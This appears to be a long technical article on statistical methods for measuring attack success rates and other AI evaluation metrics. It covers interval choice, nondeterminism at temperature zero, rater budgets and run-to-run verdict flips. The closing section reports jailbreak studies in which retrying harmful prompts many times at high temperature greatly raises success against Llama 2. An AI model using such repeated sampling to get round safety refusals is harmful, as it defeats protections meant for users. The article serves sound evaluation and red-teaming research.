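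| Successful attacks | Normal interval | Wilson interval | Bayesian interval, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 16.1% | 0.1% to 16.1% |
| 1 of 20 | −4.6% to 14.6% | 0.9% to 23.6% | 1.2% to 23.8% |
| 2 of 200 | −0.4% to 2.4% | 0.3% to 3.6% | 0.3% to 3.5% |
| 24 of 200 (the baseline) | 7.5% to 16.5% | 8.2% to 17.2% | 8.2% to 17.2% |

The Clopper–Pearson interval, calculated from exact binomial probabilities, guarantees at least 95% coverage and usually has more. At a 1% ASR with 100 attacks, its coverage is 98%, compared with 92% for the Wilson interval. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Bayesian interval because Clopper–Pearson is wider than necessary. A developer who has to guarantee that an ASR is below a ceiling could still reasonably prefer Clopper–Pearson.

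### When no attack succeeds

A result of zero successes is common in safety testing and easy to overread. If the true rate is p, the chance that n independent attacks all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the one-sided 95% upper bound,

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is close to 3/n once n exceeds about 20. Zero successes in 20 attacks is therefore compatible with a true ASR of up to 14%, and zero in 200 with up to 1.5%. (The upper ends of the two-sided Clopper–Pearson intervals are 16.8% and 1.8%.) To show that the ASR is below 1%, a developer needs 299 attacks without a success, and to show that it is below 0.1%, almost 3,000.

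The bound depends on the number of unrelated attacks, so 20 attacks run ten times each don't count as 200. If 200 different attacks form 25 families, and all variants in a family succeed or fail together, the bound rises from 1.5% to 11%.

### Comparing two systems

Bowyer and colleagues also simulated comparisons between two systems. When the systems' verdicts were independent, the normal interval for the difference had coverage far below its stated level on small data sets. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for comparing two proportions, gave intervals that were too wide. Its intervals for the odds ratio were infinitely wide in 43.5% of the data sets with three questions and in 1.9% of those with 100. The Bayesian method draws many pairs of rates from the two Beta distributions and takes the middle 95% of their differences. Its coverage was close to the stated level at every sample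 size.

The simulations of paired comparisons generated correlated verdicts for two models answering the same questions, with the correlation drawn at random from a distribution that favoured positive values. Every non-Bayesian method tested, including the interval based on the paired standard error, had poor coverage on small sets. The normal and Bayesian intervals had very similar coverage when the two models were equally good, but the Bayesian intervals had better coverage when the models differed.

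The paired interval can collapse to zero width, just as the interval for a single rate can. With 20 items and the 11% flip rate from the running example, there are no flips about 10% of the time, so the estimated difference and its standard error are both zero. The exact McNemar test, which the simulations didn't include, keeps its false-alarm rate below 5% at any sample size. But it can detect very little with 20 items, because a two-sided p-value below 0.05 requires at least six flips, and fewer than 2% of such evaluations would have that many.

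At the sample size of the running example, the choice of method matters much less. If the two ASRs are treated as independent, the Bayesian interval for the drop runs from about −0.8 to 10.7 points, and the normal interval from −0.7 to 10.7. The Bayesian analysis also gives the probability that the candidate is safer, about 95% here. Keeping the pairing raises that probability to 98%, under a prior that makes every combination of rates for the four cells of the table equally plausible.

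Families of related questions are harder to handle. In the simulations with grouped questions, Miller's clustered standard error also gave intervals that were too narrow on small sets, and only a Bayesian model that included the groups had the right coverage. The number of families probably matters more than the number of items, so a developer with 200 attacks in 25 families should treat even the clustered interval as somewhat too narrow.

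### How much the Bayesian results depend on the prior

These simulations favour the Bayesian methods because the true accuracies were drawn from a uniform distribution, which was also the prior used for the Bayesian intervals. When the prior matches the distribution of the true values, Bayesian intervals are mathematically guaranteed to have the right average coverage.

Bowyer and colleagues therefore repeated the tests with true values drawn from other distributions, including one centred on 17%, which is closer to a typical ASR, and with accuracies fixed at 50%, 80% and 95%. On small sets the mismatched prior often made the Bayesian intervals too wide, but their coverage was generally at least as good as that of the normal intervals, and the problem faded quickly as the sets grew. These results still favour the Bayesian methods, but less strongly than the main results do.

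Averaging over all possible accuracies also understates the problem for safety work. The 92.5% coverage with 100 questions is an average that includes many systems with accuracies near 50%, for which the normal interval works well. When the true attack success rate is 1%, the normal interval has only 63% coverage with 100 items.

### Where Miller's formulas still apply

Miller's intervals rely on the central limit theorem. Bowyer and colleagues accept such intervals for sets with thousands of items and warn against them for sets with fewer than a few hundred. They deliberately do not name a fixed cut-off.

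The reliability of the normal interval for an attack success rate (ASR) depends more on the number of successful attacks than on the total number of attacks. With 14 or more attacks, the interval extends below zero if one, two or three succeed, but not if four or more do. Even 1,000 attacks can be too few if the true ASR is 0.1%, because there is a 37% chance that none succeed. But with 200 attacks and a true ASR of 12%, the normal interval has about 94% coverage, which is good enough for most purposes.

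Miller's variance formulas are exact for independent items, even in small samples. The errors in small samples come from estimating the variance from the data and from assuming that the sample mean is normally distributed. The formulas are therefore still useful for planning how to divide a budget between items and repeats, even when a Wilson or Bayesian interval is better for reporting the result.

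The Wilson interval doesn't apply to every metric. Bowyer and colleagues note that it is unclear how to build a normal interval for pass@k, the any-of-k rate, from estimates of each item's success probability. But if the developer tries every attack exactly k times, each attack has one yes-or-no result, and the Wilson interval applies.

### Which truth the interval should contain

Coverage also depends on whether the target is the rate on these 200 attacks, which NIST calls benchmark accuracy, or the rate on similar attacks, which it calls generalized accuracy. NIST's February 2026 report compares methods for estimating both, using simulated data and results from 22 frontier models.

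For benchmark accuracy, the ordinary interval is too wide because it includes item noise even though the items are fixed. If 24 of the 200 attacks always succeed and the rest never do, the ASR on this list is exactly 12%, with no uncertainty. For generalized accuracy, the ordinary interval is valid, and more runs per item make it narrower. The running example assumed item noise of 0.03 and response noise of 0.08. With five runs per attack, the standard error of the difference is then 0.9 points on the fixed list and 1.5 points on similar attacks.

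NIST also tests generalized linear mixed models, which calculate the chance of success from a system's ability and a question's difficulty. These models treat the difficulties as draws from a common distribution. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the mixed model gave the narrowest intervals for generalized accuracy, followed by averaging repeated runs and then the simple average. The accuracy estimates were similar across the three methods.

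The extra precision comes from extra assumptions, and NIST claims it only for models that fit the data. Attack sets may not fit well, because a defended system can resist most attacks every time and fail on a few almost every time, which is far from a bell-shaped spread of difficulties. A mixed model gives some means of checking the fit, and its difficulty estimates can also help find faulty items. On GPQA-Diamond, those estimates were only weakly related to the question writers' difficulty labels.

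### HiBayES and evaluations with fewer than 20 results

Agent evaluations are often too expensive to run hundreds of times. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a Bayesian framework from the UK AI Security Institute for such cases, including evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. It uses partial pooling, which draws on results from one group of items to help estimate results for related groups. If a system resists nearly every attack in nine families and the tenth has only three variants, partial pooling moves the estimate for the tenth towards those for the other nine. This makes the estimate more stable but can hide a real weakness in that family.

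With so few results, the prior strongly influences the estimate. Two of the paper's examples use a normal prior for overall performance, centred on 50%, with a standard deviation of 1 on the log-odds scale, where a rate p becomes ln(p/(1 − p)). This puts 95% of the prior probability between 12% and 88%. That is reasonable for an ordinary benchmark, but an ASR of 1% is 4.6 standard deviations from the centre. If none of 20 attacks succeeded, the estimated ASR would be about 11% with this prior alone and 4.5% with a uniform prior.

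The priors for differences matter even more when a developer compares two systems. In the example comparing GPT-4o with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the prior for the spread between models has a scale of only 0.1 in log-odds. The running example's drop from 12% to 7% is a difference of 0.59 on that scale. With 200 attacks per system, priors this tight would pull most of the five-point drop towards zero. The paper's coding and reasoning data sets had 257 to 3,498 items each, enough to outweigh the prior. A developer with 20 items would need much wider priors for differences, and should report how the conclusion changes with them. Luettgau and colleagues recommend simulating data from the priors beforehand to check whether the results are plausible.

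The framework's rule for equivalence is also risky with small samples. Under this rule, two systems are different if their intervals don't overlap and equivalent if one interval lies inside the other. Suppose four of 20 attacks succeed against the baseline and 28 of 200 against the candidate. The candidate's interval lies inside the baseline's, so the two would count as equivalent, even though the baseline's true ASR could be anywhere from about 8% to 42%. An equivalence test with a margin chosen in advance avoids this problem.

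The paper's three examples use real evaluations, where the true values are unknown, so they can't show how often the intervals contain the true values. The small-data example used GAIA, a benchmark of 165 agent tasks, with ten attempts per task and model. It had 11,650 results across all models and settings, so data were scarce only for individual tasks. On most tasks, the models either always passed or always failed. Luettgau and colleagues handled this with a statistical model that gives each task its own success rate. This approach would probably suit attack data too.

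### How many human raters

The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds* describes a simulation of judge noise that researchers at Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology ran. They fitted a simulator to five real sets of human ratings, covering toxicity, chatbot safety and offensiveness across cultures. They generated ratings for two models, one worse than the other by a controlled amount, and tested thousands of ways to divide a rating budget between items and raters.

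They concluded that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few, and that capturing the range of human opinion generally takes more than ten. About 1,000 ratings could be enough if divided well between the number of items and the number of raters per item. Many items with a few raters each worked better for measuring accuracy against the majority verdict, while fewer items with many raters each worked better for comparing the full distribution of opinions.

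The variance formula from earlier explains the first of these results. With a fixed number of ratings, adding items reduces both item noise and judge noise, while adding raters per item reduces only judge noise. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) similarly found that rating each document once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. For an ASR based on yes-or-no verdicts, a developer should therefore usually add attacks rather than raters. Several raters per response can still help when good attacks are scarce. If each rater independently gets 10% of verdicts wrong, a majority vote of three gets 2.8% wrong, and the measured ASR gap between two systems rises from 80% to 94% of its true size.

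A total of 1,000 ratings won't be enough for every comparison. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that with mean absolute error as the metric, even a test with 1,000 items needed at least 25 raters per item, or 25,000 ratings. Comparing models that were more similar took more ratings.

Raters also carry habits such as harshness from one item to the next. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) simulated this and found higher p-values. On DICES, a set of chatbot safety ratings, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 for one metric. Having each rater score both systems' responses is especially important when there are only a few raters.

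### The limits of three to five runs

Some developers run the whole evaluation a few times per system and compare the overall scores, often with the Mann–Whitney test. This test ranks all the scores together and checks whether one system's scores tend to rank higher. With three runs of each system and no ties, there are 20 ways to divide the six ranks between the systems, all equally likely if the systems don't differ. In two of them, every score from one system is above every score from the other. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is therefore 2/20, or 0.10, so the test can't give a significant result at the 5% level, however large the difference.

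Some software replaces the exact calculation with a normal approximation. When each group has three runs and every run in one group scores higher than every run in the other, the approximation without a continuity correction gives a p-value of 0.0495. This is just under the 0.05 threshold, but the result isn't significant under the exact calculation.

A few runs also say little about how much the scores vary. The table assumes that overall scores are normally distributed.

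| Runs per system | Smallest two-sided Mann–Whitney p-value | 95% interval for the true standard deviation, as a multiple of the estimate | Coverage of the mean ± 1.96 standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.5 to 6.3 | 81% |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.6 to 3.7 | 86% |
| 5 | 0.008 | 0.6 to 2.9 | 88% |
| 10 | 0.00001 | 0.7 to 1.8 | 92% |

If three runs have a standard deviation of two points, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from one point to almost 13. Student's t-distribution allows for this uncertainty by replacing the multiplier 1.96 with 4.30, which widens the margin of error for the mean from 2.3 points to 5.0.

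### What whole-run tests give up

Ortin (2026), in *SafeLLM4SE*, offers a way to avoid using too few runs in software-engineering evaluations. The method starts with a minimum number of runs, 30 in his example, and adds more until the confidence interval for the mean score is narrow enough or the budget runs out. He compared Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with Qwen2.5-Coder 7B on the 164 problems of HumanEval, using a temperature of 2.0 to exaggerate the randomness. Gemini needed 30 runs and Qwen needed 67 for an interval no more than one point wide.

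Gemini solved 93.4% of the problems on average and Qwen 82.4%. Every Gemini run scored higher than every Qwen run, and the Mann–Whitney test gave a p-value below 0.001. The interval for Gemini's 11-point lead ran from 10.3 to 11.6 points. As Ortin states, the intervals for the mean scores describe reruns of these 164 problems. They don't include item noise, which is the variation that would come from using a different set of problems.

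The published figures are enough to estimate the missing part. If the problems are independent draws from a wider population, one run's score has a standard error of √(0.934 × 0.066/164), or 1.9 points for Gemini. Response noise, measured by the standard deviation between Gemini's runs, was only 1.1 points. Subtracting the variances leaves about 1.6 points of item noise, which rerunning the same problems cannot reduce. An interval for Gemini's accuracy on similar problems would therefore be about ±3.2 points, instead of the published ±0.4.

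The 11-point lead is still significant after this correction. But with the same numbers of runs, a lead of 0.7 points would also be significant in a whole-run test, and a different set of 164 problems could easily reverse that lead.

Pairing the models' results by problem needs no extra data. Ortin notes that results on individual problems form natural pairs, though his example compares whole runs as independent samples. Averaging each model's results on each problem and analysing the 164 differences would give an interval that also applies to similar problems.

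## Reruns of an unchanged system: what deterministic decoding does and does not fix

A developer can measure an evaluation's noise without a simulation by running it twice on the same system. The true difference is zero, so any gap between the two scores is noise. In the reruns described below, between 1% and 13% of verdicts changed even at temperature zero, where the system always picks the most probable next token and many people expect no gap.

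### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same answer

Because computers round after each addition, the order in which they add numbers can change the result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives an extreme example. Computing (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1, but computing 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

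Thinking Machines argues that a language model's calculations can vary between identical requests because the server's batch size, the number of requests it processes together, changes. People often blame the many processors on a graphics chip, which may finish their parts of a sum in an unpredictable order, but a chip that repeats one matrix multiplication on the same data gets exactly the same result every time. With a large batch, each processor can add up a whole row of numbers. With a small batch, several processors may share a row so that none sits idle, which changes the order of the additions and can change the result. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the server, which a developer testing through a provider can neither see nor control.

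To measure the effect, Thinking Machines gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different responses, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

The remedy is to add the numbers in an order that doesn't depend on the batch size. Thinking Machines rewrote the relevant kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on the chip. For example, its attention kernel splits a long sum into pieces of fixed size, whereas the usual method fixes the number of pieces and lets their size vary. With these batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 responses were identical.

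This made the server slower. Producing 1,000 short responses from a smaller Qwen model took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 with the first batch-invariant version and 42 after an improvement to the attention kernel. The engineers had not put much effort into speed, so the slowdown may shrink. The guarantee holds for only one combination of hardware and software. If the candidate runs on new chips and the baseline ran on old ones, the arithmetic can still differ.

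A judge would probably give all 80 of these different short biographies the same safety label. The number of distinct responses is therefore a poor predictor of how much an attack success rate (ASR) will vary.

### Close calls and long responses

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured how much the probabilities a model assigns to tokens change between runs. They ran four open models 50 times on each of four types of chip, three from NVIDIA and one from Huawei, while varying the batch size and the other prompts in the batch. About 90% of the token probabilities they tracked changed by less than 0.01% across the 50 runs, and only about 1% changed by as much as 5%.

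The large movements occurred where the probabilities were not close to 0% or 100%. A model gives each possible token a raw score, and a function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities. The raw scores varied by similar amounts everywhere, but a given change in score moves a probability most when that probability is near 50%. In a choice between two tokens, raising one token's score by 0.1 moves its probability from 50% to 52.5%, but from 1% to only 1.1%.

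The pattern was nearly the same for all four models, all four chips, and versions of Google's Gemma from 270 million to 12 billion parameters. Variation grew with the batch size. The models' arithmetic is about equally noisy, so Fu and colleagues infer that some models give less stable answers because they have more near-ties between candidate tokens or write longer responses.

At temperature zero, the output can change between runs only where the two most likely tokens are nearly tied. If the leading token has a probability of 70% and the next has 30%, a shift of a few points makes no difference. But longer responses are more likely to contain a near-tie. If one token in 1,000 is close enough to change between runs, a ten-token answer has a 1% chance of containing such a token, and a 1,000-token answer has a 63% chance. An attack that the system refuses with near certainty should therefore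 get the same verdict every time, while a borderline attack on an agent that writes thousands of tokens may not.

Fu and colleagues also expect numerical noise to have a noticeable effect on text at higher temperatures, but it matters less there for an evaluation's error bars. If a token's probability varies around 50% and the variations average out, the system still picks that token half the time, so the noise adds nothing to the variance of a single attempt. A heavy server load that shifted many responses the same way would be a bigger problem, because it would affect a whole run at once.

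### How many verdicts change

Kübler and colleagues measured flips directly. They ran Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, a small Meta model, on six question sets totaling 25,282 items, then made four changes that in theory should be lossless.

| Change from the original run | Change in accuracy | Verdicts that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Same command run again | +0.02 points | 1.3% |
| Different software for running the model | +0.08 points | 2.8% |
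| One chip instead of eight | +0.01 points | 2.4% |
| A100 chips instead of H100 | +0.14 points | 2.7% |

None of the four showed a significant loss. In the plain rerun, 163 items went from right to wrong and 168 from wrong to right, close to the even split expected by chance.

Of the 331 flips in the plain rerun, 328 came from MATH, a set of 5,000 difficult mathematics problems, where 6.6% of verdicts changed. No verdicts changed on four of the other sets, which have 19,741 questions in total. MATH probably had more flips because its problems need long written solutions. Attack tests also need full responses, so 6.6% is probably a better guide to their flip rate than the overall 1.3%.

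Moving to A100 chips flipped verdicts on all six sets, including the four that the plain rerun had left unchanged. On one of these sets, MuSR, four of 756 verdicts changed, all from wrong to right, which raised the model's score by half a point. A developer who reruns the baseline on the same machine may therefore underestimate the noise in a comparison that also changes the machine.

Agents can be much less stable. *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of coding agents that build websites, contains an accidental rerun. Two of its test conditions differ only in what happens after a first attempt fails, so the first attempts should match. At temperature zero, 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) changed between pass and fail. For a second model, 104 of 820 (12.7%) changed, and the pass rate on one project of about 20 tasks went from 60% to 25%. If tasks flipped independently, a 35-point swing would be more than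 four standard errors, so tasks within a project probably tend to flip together, like attacks from the same family.

The 11.5% is close to the 11% flip rate in the running example. On 200 attacks, a system as unstable as the agents in *WatchPoint* would produce about 23 flips when compared with itself, while the baseline and candidate differed on 22.

Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, may also vary more. Kübler and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Yuan and colleagues in which accuracy deviated by up to 9% under changes that should not have affected it, though a typical deviation would be smaller.

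Rerunning each system once also measures the response noise, which was only assumed in the running example. If an attack succeeds with probability a on each attempt, two runs disagree with probability 2a(1 − a), which is twice the response variance. Suppose 9% of verdicts flip when the baseline is rerun and 7% when the candidate is. Response noise then adds (0.09 + 0.07)/2, or 0.08, to the variance of the per-attack difference, which matches the value assumed earlier. With 200 attacks this estimate is rough, but it is good enough to show whether repeats would help.

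### Telling a small loss from numerical noise

A useful test has to ignore harmless flips and still catch real damage. Kübler and colleagues checked whether their one-sided McNemar test does this on quantised models, which store numbers with fewer bits to save memory and time. They compared it with two rules of thumb from earlier work on compression. Under one rule, a loss is a fall in accuracy of more than two points, and under the other, it is a flip in at least 5% of verdicts.

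| Model and change | Drop in accuracy | Flips | 2-point rule | 5% flip rule | Paired test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, plain rerun | none | 1.3% | No loss | No loss | No loss |
| Llama 8B, 8-bit model (FP8) | none | 8.7% | No loss | Loss | No loss |
| Llama 8B, 8-bit attention | 0.79 points | 9.0% | No loss | Loss | Loss |
| Llama 8B, 4-bit weights | 1.73 points | 12.6% | No loss | Loss | Loss |
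| Llama 70B, 8-bit attention | 0.29 points | 4.2% | No loss | No loss | Loss |
| Llama 70B, 8-bit integers | 0.61 points | 4.2% | No loss | No loss | Loss |
| Mistral Small, 4-bit weights | 0.87 points | 10.6% | No loss | Loss | Loss |

The two-point rule misses every loss in the table. The flip rule misses both losses in the 70B model and wrongly flags a loss in the 8-bit version of the 8B model, whose accuracy did not fall. It would also have flagged a loss for the unchanged agents in *WatchPoint*.

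The two 8-bit versions of Llama 8B show why the direction of flips matters. Their flip rates are almost equal, but in the version with 8-bit attention, 1,241 items went from right to wrong and 1,042 went from wrong to right. In the other version, 1,095 went from right to wrong and 1,106 from wrong to right.

The paper uses three tests to combine results from the six sets of questions. One pools all the flips, one uses the set with the most significant drop, and one combines the six p-values with Fisher's method. In simulations, pooling worked best when a loss affected every set, and the most-significant-drop test worked best when it affected only one. The most-significant-drop test would therefore suit a developer who worries that a candidate has become vulnerable to one type of attack.

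Kübler and colleagues report a loss if any of the three p-values is below 0.05, which allows a false-alarm rate of up to 15%, although the rate was usually lower in their simulations. One possible false alarm involves a version of Llama 8B with 8-bit weights, which lost only 0.11 points overall. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, 17 of its answers got worse and four got better, and two of the three tests were significant, with p-values of about 0.013. The loss could be real and confined to hard science questions, but the paper reports 17 such comparisons without correcting for their number, so at least one false alarm would be unsurprising.

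Few safety teams could detect losses this small, because finding a true change of 0.3 points with 80% power takes about 29,000 items when the flip rate is 4.2%. A developer with 200 attacks can use the same test, but only to find changes about ten times as large.

### Stable averages can hide unstable answers

Many individual answers can change between runs even when the overall score barely moves. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, asked models the same multiple-choice questions ten times at temperatures of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0. They counted an answer as consistent if the model chose the same option at least nine times.

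On MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge, small models typically answered 50% to 80% of questions consistently at a temperature of 0.3. Llama-3-8B answered 53% consistently, but the standard deviation of its overall accuracy across the ten runs was only 0.4 points, because changes from right to wrong mostly cancelled changes from wrong to right. Three models with roughly 50 to 80 billion parameters answered at least 96% of questions consistently at the same temperature, though the researchers caution that these models may have seen some of the questions in training.

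The cancellation is weaker in a small test. On MedQA, which has 1,273 medical questions, the score of one of IBM's 8-billion-parameter Granite models had a standard deviation of half a point between runs. With 200 similar questions, the standard deviation would be about 1.3 points, and two runs would typically differ by about 1.8 points.

A stable average is also not enough if one particular failure would be very harmful. Pinhanez and colleagues point out that occasional bad language may be tolerable, but encouraging someone to end their life even once is not. A developer who cares about such failures has to check each item across repeats, because the overall ASR does not show which attacks work only some of the time.

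### Whether to test at temperature zero

At temperature zero, the system gives nearly the same response each time, which makes it easier for a developer to investigate why a verdict changed after a software update. Repeats add little, so one run per item is usually enough. Temperature zero is a sensible default for checking that a move to new servers has not altered the model, as in the Llama experiments above.

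Miller objects that lowering the temperature can turn response noise into item noise. In his worked example from earlier, where the chances of success on each item are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the response variance is 1/6 and the item variance is 1/12, for a total of 1/4. If each item has two possible answers and the system always gives the more probable one at temperature zero, it succeeds every time on half the items and never on the other half. The response variance falls to zero, but the item variance rises to 1/4, so the total is unchanged.

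With 200 items, the standard errors are:

| Runs per item | Normal sampling | Temperature zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 points | 3.5 points |
| 2 | 2.9 points | 3.5 points |
| 4 | 2.5 points | 3.5 points |
| No limit | 2.0 points | 3.5 points |

Rerunning the test at temperature zero gives the same score each time, which a developer may mistake for precision. As an estimate of performance on similar items, the score is no more precise than one from a single run with normal sampling, and repeats can't improve it. If the developer can run each item only once, temperature zero is no less precise than normal sampling in this example, but normal sampling is better with several runs.

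The other part of the objection is that temperature zero measures something different. In the earlier case, every attack has a 12% chance of success per attempt, so an attacker with ten attempts usually succeeds. If temperature zero always produces the more probable outcome, every attack fails and the measured ASR is zero.

Deterministic decoding can also distort a comparison in either direction. If an attack works 60% of the time on the baseline and 40% on the candidate, temperature zero would exaggerate the 20-point difference by making the attack always succeed against the baseline and always fail against the candidate. If the attack works 40% of the time on the baseline and 10% on the candidate, it would always fail against both, and the 30-point difference would disappear.

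The effect of deterministic decoding is hard to predict because the system picks the most probable token at each step, which need not lead to the most probable outcome. Suppose a response opens with a refusal 40% of the time and with each of three helpful phrases 20% of the time. At temperature zero, the system always opens with the refusal, although it complies in 60% of normally sampled responses.

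Temperature can greatly affect some models' scores and hardly change others'. In the MMLU-Redux tests, Llama-3-8B scored 59.0% at a temperature of 0.3 and 42.8% at 1.0, while Llama-3.3-70B scored 80.5% at both. Llama-3-8B led a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model by 10.5 points at the lower temperature but trailed it by 3.7 at the higher one. *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026), which tested how well GPT 5.4 finds faults in software requirements, found little effect, with median accuracy of 64% at temperature zero and 66% at 1.0. Results still varied between runs at the low settings.

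*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a benchmark covering 30 languages, runs its translation task only at temperature zero and supports that choice with an equivalence analysis. The analysis is a good way to justify the choice, but its conclusion doesn't transfer to attacks, because the translation score measures how well a typical output preserves meaning, whereas an attack success rate often depends on outputs that a system rarely gives.

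A safety developer could run a pilot set of attacks at temperature zero and at the system's normal temperature, then use an equivalence test to check whether the difference between the baseline and the candidate is the same at both settings. It may not be, because two systems can respond differently to a change in temperature. Without evidence that the difference is the same, it is safer to test at the temperature users will get and use part of the testing budget for repeated runs. If the deployed system runs at temperature zero, testing at that setting is appropriate.

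### Seeds, greedy decoding, batch-invariant kernels and stored responses

Developers use several techniques to make evaluations reproducible, and each removes a different kind of variation.

| Technique | What it removes between runs | What can still vary |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed random seed | Differences in the random numbers used to choose tokens | Numerical differences, which can still change a choice |
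| Greedy decoding (temperature zero) | All deliberate randomness | Numerical differences, which can still break a near-tie |
| Batch-invariant kernels | Numerical differences caused by server load | Random choice of tokens; differences between chips or software versions |
| Stored responses | All response noise when a judge scores them again | Judge noise |

A fixed seed makes the system use the same sequence of random numbers each time. Unlike greedy decoding, it doesn't change the sampling probabilities, so the evaluation still measures the system at its normal temperature. But it only repeats one draw, so if that draw happened to favour the candidate, every rerun will too. Running the evaluation with several recorded seeds makes the results reproducible and also gives an estimate of the noise.

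Batch-invariant kernels produce identical responses only when combined with a fixed seed or greedy decoding, because they don't remove the randomness in token sampling. They also require control of the server, which developers don't have when they test a model through an outside provider.

Storing responses lets a developer change the judge without running the systems again. Burkert and colleagues keep every translation for this reason. When a provider retires one of their three judge models, they can score the stored translations with its replacement. They never mix judge panels in one set of results.

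Scoring can be a substantial source of noise even when the outputs are fixed. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents speed up programs, rescored 173 stored submissions, and the correctness verdict changed for ten. Seven of the ten produced numbers that were within the allowed error in one scoring and outside it in another, and the other three failed to run once. Scoring accounted for about a third of the variance between independent runs, but this estimate is very imprecise (the 95% interval for the ratio is 0.07 to 3.30).

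Stored responses are misleading if someone mistakes them for fresh ones. Pinhanez and colleagues avoided commercial models partly because providers may use undisclosed caches, which return a saved answer to a repeated prompt. Ten identical refusals from a cache are one observation, and counting them as ten would make the system look more consistent than it is.

None of these techniques reduces item noise, which comes from the choice of attacks.

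### Changes of setup that look like changes in the model

A significance test can show that two configurations behave differently, but not why. Kübler and colleagues ran OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b on two hard question sets, with 24 runs per question. A plain rerun changed its accuracy by half a point. Cutting its context window (the amount of text it can handle at once) from 128,000 to 32,000 tokens reduced accuracy from 65.6% to 58.6%. The model had not changed, but anyone who compared the two scores without knowing about the smaller context window would have concluded that it had become worse.

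Software faults can have even larger effects. The 4-bit version of Llama 70B scored 17.7%, compared with 57.2% for the original. Kübler and colleagues suspected a bug in the program that served the model, and a spot check with different software showed a much smaller loss. They also dropped MATH from the 70B tests because a mismatch in how answers were read gave even the original model a score near zero. The same kind of fault could make a candidate look safe in an attack test. The ASR will fall if the scoring program can't read the candidate's output format and counts unreadable responses as failed attacks.

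Sometimes a second change accompanies the intended one. When the researchers tested 8-bit attention on Llama 8B, another bug forced them to run MATH on one chip, although the original run had used eight. The change in chips might have caused part of the 0.79-point loss. But in the published counts without MATH, 793 items got worse and 695 got better, which still gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.006, so the change in chips doesn't explain the loss.

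The most direct protection is to rerun the baseline alongside the candidate, on the same servers and with the same software, limits and judge. Mixing the two systems' requests in random order also prevents a busy hour from affecting only one of them. If the candidate needs new servers, the baseline should run on them too.

Comparing the baseline's new score with its old one reliably reveals only large shifts in the setup. With 200 attacks and 7% of verdicts flipping between runs, a two-sided test has 80% power only for shifts of about five points or more, and five points is the size of the improvement in the running example. Evaluators therefore need to compare the candidate's score with the new baseline score, even when the two baseline scores appear to agree.

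## Repeated-run studies of attack success, refusals and judges

Most of the reruns described so far used questions with known answers. Attack tests are harder to repeat because an attacker may try the same request many times and a judge has to decide whether each response is harmful. The number of attempts and the judge's decisions can each change an attack success rate (ASR) by far more than the five-point difference between the baseline and the candidate in the running example.

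### Two conditions for comparing attack success rates

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat each attack success rate (ASR) as an estimate of an underlying probability and set two conditions for comparing two ASRs. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the underlying probabilities are worth comparing. A medical trial would fail this condition if it compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. The second, measurement validity, is that each ASR measures its probability accurately, which requires suitable prompts and a judge that applies the intended definition of harm. Significance tests check neither condition because they address only sampling error.

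A 2023 comparison of two attack methods by Huang and colleagues fails the first condition. They reported that their method succeeded on 89% of prompts against a version of Llama 2, and an established method on 31%. But they generated 392 responses per prompt with their own method and judged the most promising one, while the established method got a single response. A prompt with only a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts, so the gap is very weak evidence that their method is better.

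To see how much the counting rule matters, Chouldechova and colleagues ran 100 harmful prompts on Llama 2 13B Chat at 49 decoding settings, with 49 responses per prompt at each setting, and then added two higher temperatures. The one-attempt ASR stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the any-of-49 rate rose with temperature. (The one-attempt rate of the smaller 7B model rose more, so the flat result doesn't hold for every model.)

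Raising the temperature made many prompts less likely to succeed, but it gave prompts that had almost never succeeded a small chance of success. These effects roughly cancel in the average but not in the any-of-49 rate, because a prompt whose chance rises from zero to 5% per attempt has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 49. A candidate policy that raises the temperature could therefore leave the one-attempt ASR unchanged but make the system much weaker against an attacker who retries.

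In a second experiment, the researchers ran 160 unmodified prompts 50 times each on Llama 2 7B Chat at a temperature of 2.0, and 83% of the prompts succeeded at least once. Chu and colleagues, who wrote the prompts, had reported success rates of 31% for a single attempt and 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods, each with about 50 attempts. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different judges, but it suggests that a developer who tests a filter against an elaborate attack with 50 attempts may mostly be measuring the effect of repetition.

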